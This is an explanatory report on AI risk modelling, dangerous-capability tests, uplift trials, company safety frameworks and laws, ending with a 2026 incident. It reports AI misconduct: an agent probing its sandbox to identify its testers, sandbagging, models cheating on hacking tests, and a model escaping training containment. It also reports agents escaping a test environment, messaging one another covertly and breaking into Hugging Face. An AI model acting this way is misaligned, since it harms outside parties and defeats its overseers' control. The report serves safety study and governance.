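The input that AI changes most is not necessarily the one that causes most of the uncertainty. If the number of groups with AI ranges from 10 to 90, the expected loss ranges from $36 million to $324 million. If the chance of success ranges from 8% to 18%, the loss ranges only from $72 million to $162 million. Counting the groups is therefore the best first step toward a firmer estimate.

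### Nine scenarios for cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has modelled nine scenarios in this way. They range from amateurs who defraud small firms by email to a state agency that steals designs from an arms manufacturer. SaferAI's researchers explain the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and apply it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

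For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly loss without useful AI, drawing on official reports, security companies' data and past cases. Their published example concerns gangs of about ten people who lock smaller companies' files, steal copies and demand a ransom. They started with roughly 700 criminal groups of all sizes, estimated what share had the right size, targets and methods, and arrived at ten. The expected loss was

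10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The number of gangs alone could plausibly be from 1 to 40. As a check, the researchers scaled up the gangs' ransom income to the whole trade and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, counted for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, and the cost of getting a company running again makes up four-fifths of the estimated loss.

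To add AI, the researchers had to connect an AI system's test results with what criminals could do with it. They took hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests and asked experts to estimate each input if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, did this for the ransom scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each had to give about 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five experts with different backgrounds.

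The expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and it rose most for email fraud by amateurs. The estimates were higher still with AI that could solve every task in the tests. The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

The seven out of nine cannot stand for cyberattacks in general, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The two decreases, in espionage by a top state agency and in ransom attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought that current AI might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the ones for attacks without AI. That can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers calculated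 the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

An estimate that ranges from 1 to 40, with a most likely value of 10, averages 13.5. Narrowing the range to 8–12 lowers the average to 10, so the expected loss falls by about a quarter even though the most likely value stays the same.

Human experts and experts simulated by an AI both judged the ransom scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Even using the AI's estimates alone, 90% of the simulated yearly losses with 2025's best AI fell anywhere between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models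 more useful for comparing risks.

### Rough bands instead of exact figures

There is even less historical data on many AI dangers than on cybercrime. For these, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands that might each cover a factor of ten.

The assessor starts from what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. She works forwards from each of these features to the harms it could lead to, and backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. This should reveal dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss. She records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

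As Touzet and colleagues summarise the proposal, it has six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine of likelihood. The likelihood of a harmful scenario is

P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

Suppose tests have shown that the capability exists, and the assessor puts the chance of misuse between 1% and 10% and the chance that misuse leads to harm between 0.1% and 1%. The overall chance is then between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. This range spans a factor of 100 because each estimate spans a factor of ten, but it may still be enough for a decision. If the risk tolerance is one in a million, even the lowest figure is ten times the tolerance.

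The formula fits misuse better than loss of control, in which an AI system could do harm without anyone misusing it. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a method and a tool, so how useful they are will depend on whether assessors working separately reach similar results with them.

### Estimates and guarantees

All of these models are probabilistic, which means they estimate how likely various harms are. A deterministic analysis instead assumes that a particular failure has happened and tests whether the system can withstand it, with a result of pass or fail. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off, however rarely that happens.

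Touzet and colleagues reviewed how five industries use the two approaches.

| Industry | Probabilistic part | Deterministic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequency of core damage, releases of radioactivity and harm to the public | Plant stays within fixed limits after a severe accident, such as a major pipe break |
| Aviation | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is | Aircraft can climb after an engine failure during take-off |
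| Cybersecurity | Simulated yearly loss in money | Severity scores for known flaws, whatever the chance that someone exploits them |
| Finance | Loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days, for example | Bank survives a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession |
| Submarines | Estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verified tests and records show that the hull stays watertight |

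They draw two lessons. First, national regulators often require risk modelling, and international bodies set standards for how to do it. They suggest that AI developers could build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance. Second, every one of these industries combines probabilistic and deterministic methods, and they argue that AI should too. Cybersecurity fits this second lesson poorly, since a company can use a severity score to decide which flaw to repair first, but the score provides no guarantees.

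Deterministic tests and probabilistic models make up for each other's weaknesses. A deterministic test covers only the accidents on its list, and the chain of failures at Three Mile Island was hard to predict with such tests. Probabilistic models can include thousands of such chains, but a wrong input could make an unacceptable design look safe. A deterministic requirement that the aircraft survive an engine failure protects passengers even if the engineers have underestimated how often engines fail.

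Nobody can yet give comparable guarantees for frontier AI. Touzet and colleagues note that a general-purpose system can behave in too many ways for anyone to list all the credible accidents, and that it may find ways around a safety rule. Engineers also have no theory for calculating how a trained AI model will behave, as they do for a steel hull under pressure. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

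They also argue that the probability of some disasters has to be zero. Even the guarantees used in older industries do not achieve that. An aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still crash after losing both. A proof about an AI system would likewise hold only under its assumptions, for instance that nobody has altered the system's weights.

Deterministic tests and risk models both differ from a safety case, although either can supply evidence for one. People preparing a safety case look for enough evidence to argue that a system is safe, and may overlook possible failures that risk modellers set out to find.

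### Where the estimates are weakest

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. If so, an estimate of $108 million can show that losses exceed a $50 million limit, but not that they stay below a $200 million one.

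Other simplifications raise the estimates, so the result may not be a lower bound. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not adapt. If defenders in the invented example used AI to cut the attackers' chance of success back to 5%, the expected loss would be $45 million instead of $108 million.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the steps depend on one another. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. If it is good, each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is bad, 20% of the time. A modeller who gives each step its average chance of 50% estimates a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%, more than twice as high.

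Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI's researchers reduced the problem by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded. They also took all the inputs in each simulation run from the same expert, which kept a pessimist's high figures together. Estimating the connection between every pair of inputs would be a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

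The inputs are often expert guesses, and splitting one big guess into ten smaller ones still leaves guesses. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Using AI models as experts is cheaper but circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might give biased answers if they can infer what the estimates are for.

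Harms without precedent are the hardest to model. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying that by any effect of AI still gives zero, so the modeller has to invent a starting figure. There are also no past events to check the result against, whereas an insurer can check a flood model against flood records.

Rare, very large losses can also dominate an average. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion would add $100 million to the expected loss, nearly doubling the total in the invented example. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such events hard to estimate intuitively and suggest modelling them separately.

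They reply to critics that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks 40 gangs fit the ransom scenario, rather than ten, can quadruple the result and explain why. Jackson and colleagues add that modellers can vary each input to see which matter, and compare models from different teams. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but rank the same three safeguards in the same order, and a government may need only that ranking to spend its budget well.

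This reply is convincing for ransom attacks, because modellers can correct their inputs with new payment figures every year. It is weaker for loss of control, where a critic can mostly only replace one guess with another. People can also repeat the numbers without the assumptions behind them, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust figures that look precise. For dangers without precedent, a risk model is therefore more useful for judging where safeguards would help than for judging whether a system is safe enough to release.

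### When the damage falls in several countries

SaferAI's models express all harm as a worldwide loss in US dollars. A government cannot tell from that total how much of the damage would fall on its own people. To find that out, a modeller has to estimate the number of attacks, the chance of success and the loss for each country before combining the countries into a total. Suppose the 216 successful attacks in the invented example are divided between two countries.

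| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 120 | 96 |
| Loss per attack | $800,000 | $125,000 |
| Total loss | $96 million | $12 million |
| Average yearly income | $64,000 | $8,000 |
| Total loss in average yearly incomes | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of attacks that victims report | 50% | 12.5% |
| Reported attacks | 60 | 12 |

The poorer country bears 11% of the loss measured in dollars, but half of it measured in yearly incomes. Choosing between these measures is a value judgement, so the modeller should show both. Deaths raise the same problem because governments put different monetary values on preventing one. The modeller can avoid picking a value by listing deaths separately from monetary losses.

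Differences in reporting between countries distort the inputs. The poorer country suffers 44% of the attacks but accounts for only 17% of reported attacks. A modeller can correct for this by dividing the number of reported attacks by the share that victims report, but that share is a guess. If victims in the poorer country report 25% of attacks, the true number there is 48 rather than 96.

Even sources that seem to measure the same thing can give very different figures. Murray and colleagues found that one survey's average ransom payment was about four times another firm's figure, possibly because the first survey asked companies about their worst attack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that such variation makes it hard to test models against past losses. If two countries relied on different surveys, differences in the questions could lead a modeller to wrongly conclude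 that one country had suffered more harm than the other.

Countries may also suffer losses at the same time because they rely on the same software or AI system. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in a given year. The expected total loss is $1 billion whether or not the losses are connected. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten are hit in the same year is one in 10 billion, but if a single shared flaw causes them all, it is one in ten. Governments that plan to help one another after an attack therefore need to know the chance of a very large combined loss as well as the expected total.

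## Tests of AI systems and the limits set on them

SaferAI's models needed an estimate of how much AI helps an attacker, and the most direct way to get one is to test AI systems. Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something dangerous. Developers then compare the results with limits, most of which they set themselves.

### How testers look for dangerous abilities

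Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It asks models questions in biology and chemistry and compares their answers with those of people who have doctorates or similar experience. AISI reports that the experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By the end of 2025, frontier models were far ahead of the experts in biology and improving fast in chemistry.

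A model that can answer questions about experiments may still be unable to run one, so testers also set realistic tasks. For example, a model may have to take over a simulated company network or find the mistake in a failed experiment. These tests take longer to build, but they show whether a model can follow a plan through many steps and recover when a step goes wrong.

In red-teaming, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into several innocent-looking ones. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that finds "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, even in the best-defended systems. This kind of red-teaming tests the safeguards, but a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling them, so testers often measure ability with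 the safeguards switched off.

The most expensive method is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. Researchers call the difference in their results "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability that comes from access to AI. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled than those who don't. A trial can also show that people fail to get good help from a model that can produce the right answer.

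### A simulated attack on a company

In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, access to a simulated company network and told it to take the network over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

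AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, provided nobody notices the failures. A company with a good security team might stop the attacker after the first failure. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it initial access.

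The tests are also becoming too easy. AISI has only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models of spring 2026 solved almost all of them every time. A test that every leading model passes cannot show which model is more dangerous, or by how much. The institute is now building test networks with active defenders, which should be harder and closer to what a real attacker would face.

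### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 asked whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused, and they seem to give opposite answers.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. They were 4.16 times as accurate with access to several leading AI models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as possible.

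In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people, mostly undergraduates, work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

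So few people finished that a large effect cannot be ruled out. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The participants with AI did get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI than without it, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

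The main difference between the trials is that Zhang's participants had to produce correct answers, while Hong's had to keep cells alive. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a beginner learns a hand movement more easily by watching someone do it. The models also often recommended the wrong materials. METR (2026), whose staff included a co-author of the laboratory trial, points out that in early 2025 one model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialities. A government cannot tell from such a score how many novices could do the laboratory work.

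The laboratory result is reassuring about the AI of mid-2025 but is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. Results from earlier trials, which tested planning on paper, changed quickly. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one in which people with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it.

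Trials this large are rare, and companies sometimes make decisions with much less evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer used the result as one input to its release decision. The report states that the result is not statistically significant, covers one pathogen and was strongly affected by one outlier, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

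A trial of that size could easily miss a real danger. Suppose two groups of ten novices attempt a pass-or-fail task, and four succeed in the group with AI help and none in the other. If the AI made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it would not count as significant by the usual 5% standard. A developer could therefore report "no significant uplift" despite the four successes.

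### What tests miss

The result of a test depends on how hard the testers try. AI models can use more computing power by working on a problem for longer, and AISI found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A criminal gang or a state agency may be willing to spend more on computing power than the testers did.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. AISI ran an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with this information could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear safer than it is.

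Cheating can make a model seem better at hacking than it is. All five frontier models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model's willingness to break rules is also worrying. Since a score may be too high or too low, testers have to read the record of what the model did as well as count its successes.

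Tests can also miss rare failures, as drug trials miss rare side effects. If a chatbot gives life-threatening medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations will probably not reveal it. But a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would give such advice in about 1,000 of them.

Other harms arise when many people use the same system, and testing one copy will not reveal them. If one employer's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but she may not find work if every employer in her field uses that software. The software's error rate is the same in both cases. Evidence about such harms has to come from monitoring after release, or from studies of whole labour markets and information systems.

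### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

Someone has to decide in advance how to respond to a worrying test result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that a developer start with a risk tolerance and use a risk model to turn it into two measurable thresholds, one for an indicator of danger, such as the AI model's score on a hacking test, and one for the strength of the safeguards. Once the AI model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second.

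The framework gives a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer has to protect it at security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Level 3, on a five-level scale, is meant to stop organised criminals from stealing the model's weights.

This example uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic, which the framework leaves out. Suppose the only danger is that criminals steal the model's weights and use the model for attacks. Each year they have a 20% chance of stealing the weights under ordinary security and a 3% chance under level 3 security. Experts use the model's score to estimate how likely thieves who had the model would be to cause $500 million of damage.

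| | Score of 50% | Score of 60% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of $500 million in damage if criminals steal the model | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| Highest yearly chance of theft that meets the 1% tolerance | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly risk with ordinary security | 0.8% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly risk with level 3 security | 0.12% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| What the developer has to do | Keep ordinary security | Move to level 3 | Stop until security improves |

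At a score of 60%, ordinary security would leave the risk at five times the tolerance, while level 3 security would bring it within the tolerance. At 90%, even level 3 is too weak, and the framework requires the developer to pause development until its safeguards are good enough.

The tolerance of 1 percentage point covers all routes to the same damage. At a score of 60% with level 3 security, theft accounts for 0.75 of a point, which leaves about a quarter of a point for other routes, such as customers who jailbreak the model. A company that wanted to sell access more widely would have to make theft less likely or limit what customers could do.

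An error early in the chain can make the later estimates wrong. If testers give the model too little computing power and measure a score of 50% when a determined attacker could reach 60%, the developer will keep ordinary security and believe the risk is 0.8% when it is 5%. The chances of theft and damage are also hard to estimate, and linking test scores to risk remains difficult, according to the framework itself.

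Under the framework, regulators would set the risk tolerance through democratic processes, as aviation authorities do. Until then, companies would state their own and consult the public. When the framework was published in February 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance of this kind.

### What companies' own frameworks contain

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. These frameworks usually center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several other features they share, such as conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing.

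OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and commits the company to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a test result leads to a decision. Staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards are strong enough. An internal advisory group reviews both, judges how much risk remains, and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.

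Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard partly because of the uplift found in the company's trial with the model.

These frameworks include the last two links of the chain, the indicator and the safeguard, but not the first. In the invented example, two companies could both promise "strong security" at a score of 60%. If one company's security left a 3% chance of theft and the other's left a 10% chance, the risks would be 0.75% and 2.5%. Only the first company would meet the tolerance, and nobody could tell this from the promises.

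A threshold can be useful even without a defined risk tolerance. Testers can measure a model's score, but the chance of a catastrophe is mostly guesswork, and a company that waited for a reliable risk estimate might never add safeguards. Nuclear power similarly benefited from layered defences before engineers could calculate the chance of a meltdown.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reply that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, and improve it over time. They reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025 and found that none of them stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards.

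Collman and colleagues also object that several frameworks treat the ability measured in a test as the most a model can do. A test shows only that the model can do at least that much, and someone else may later get more out of it. The frameworks also set aside some dangers because they are poorly understood, which is why Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood danger should instead increase a company's estimate of its total risk. They also note that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

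Collman and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though not on its behalf, and believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. Few companies would accept that premise, but anyone can check the main finding, that the number is missing, by reading the documents. People who expect far less danger have reached the same conclusion.

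*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. The lack of numerical tolerances was among the most common gaps. SaferAI researchers, who also proposed the chain described above, assigned the scores, so the low marks partly reflect how far companies depart from SaferAI's own approach.

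Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem, which helps to show which gaps a company could close soon. Some problems lack a scientific answer, some involve a conflict between AI companies' practice and established risk management, and others have an agreed answer that companies have not carried out. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model is sandbagging, so that gap needs research. A company could state its risk tolerance now, but proving that a model meets it would require new science.

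### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best public evidence of what a leading developer does when test results suggest that a model may be dangerous. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

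OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September the company was sure the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards.

A second pause began after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In late September it also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, says that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests,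 which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

These decisions took time and money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a rival that skipped it could do a fifth more with the same budget for running models. Theoretical models of AI races describe this kind of competitive pressure, and OpenAI accepted the disadvantage at least for a while.

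However, the thresholds were only part of the reason for the pauses. An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helped to prompt the August pause, and an escape caused the September one. OpenAI had not been monitoring all training runs in which models could use tools, and it concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. The company also decided for itself when to pause and resume.

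Other developers did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might call for a pause. The leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The evidence needed depends on what the model can do. In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which uses test results to show that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have made that argument for Astra. The developer of such a model must argue instead that its safeguards will hold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found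 in early 2025 that no method could yet show this with high confidence for large language models.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review when a model moved from research to staff use and another when it moved to public use.

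A reviewer of such a case would want to know how quickly the company can react. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after being flagged. By November, the company could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the slow steps are detection and human judgement.

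The reviewer should also be independent. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Unlike the British nuclear regulator, these assessors have no legal power to stop the company.

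### What the law requires, and where it stops

Some of these voluntary practices have become legal duties. The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws now cover the largest developers, or soon will.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, including by trying to provoke harm; assess and reduce risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | August 2025 |
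| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's; pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade news site The Paypers. Even the maximum fine is small for these companies, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Illinois may have a greater effect by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which would let outsiders regularly compare a company's promises with its practice. It is the first state to do so, according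 to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of the four laws sets a maximum probability of disaster or requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's comes closest to setting a risk tolerance. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets each company decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable. A developer can therefore pass an audit by following its own framework, even if that framework accepts too much risk.

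Companies' internal use of their own models is another weak point. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

The laws also protect people unevenly across borders. The EU's rules apply to a developer anywhere if it offers its model in the EU, so an American company has to follow them to keep its European customers. A developer that doesn't offer its model there has no such duty, even if a criminal uses the model against a hospital in Lyon. American states likewise have little authority over a company that neither works nor sells in them. A government with no AI law, such as Malawi's, has no right to the incident reports that California receives about a model that Malawians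 use.

People in such countries benefit when a developer applies the same safeguards everywhere, which is often cheaper than keeping separate versions of a model. That protection may not last long. AISI and its testers found that the best downloadable models of mid-2026 were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may be longer for the most recent advances, such as Mythos Preview's. This delay gives a hospital abroad some months to repair its software before attackers can run a comparable model on their own computers.

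## Recorded incidents: a failure that spread between organisations

Incident records can show things that expert forecasts and tests in artificial settings miss, such as whether the people on call take an alarm seriously. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The case is unusually well documented because both companies and two outside research groups published accounts of it.

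### What incident databases count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that collects press articles about AI and classifies the events they describe. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. Engineers use "hazard" more broadly and would call a wet floor a hazard even when nothing happens.

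The OECD monitor's entry on this case, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, labels it an incident because the break-in was a harm that had already occurred. An AI system generated both the label and the explanation from press coverage. Since the label depends on the outcome, the same behaviour by the same agents could have counted as a hazard in May and an incident in July. Hazards therefore deserve at least as much attention as incidents from anyone who wants early warnings.

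Counts of reported incidents are a poor guide to how often AI does harm. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the American standards agency NIST, Thompson shows that entries in the AI Incident Database, another public collection, are growing rapidly, but warns that most harm from AI goes unreported. Suppose there are 2,000 incidents every year, and the press covers 5% of them one year and 10% the next. The number of new entries would rise from 100 to 200 even though there were no more incidents than before.

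Thompson also asks how to move beyond press reports and voluntary disclosure, and what should count as an incident, a hazard or a near miss. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that never searches. Confidential reporting reduces this problem in aviation, but AI developers have no similar system on that scale.

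### Eight weeks of warning signs

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop | |
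| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, take it offline and tell the software's maker about the flaw | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Unaware of the break-in | Agents break in over a weekend; security staff detect and stop them |
| 16 July | | Announces the attack, attacker unknown, and says it has told the police |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | |
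| 19 July | A new alarm; staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Monitoring worked several times, but the next step in the risk-management cycle failed. Staff who investigated the June alarm traced it to the test and saw that agents were leaving one another messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do. The leaders responsible for incident response could have acted on this information, but they had not grasped it when they repaired the damage and let testing resume in early July. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

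The response on 19 July was also slow. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm, and in the meantime agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later set a target of about an hour from warning to pause.

OpenAI concluded that the controls meant to prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. Clifford Beck had made much the same point about nuclear reactors in the 1960s.

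### Who was affected

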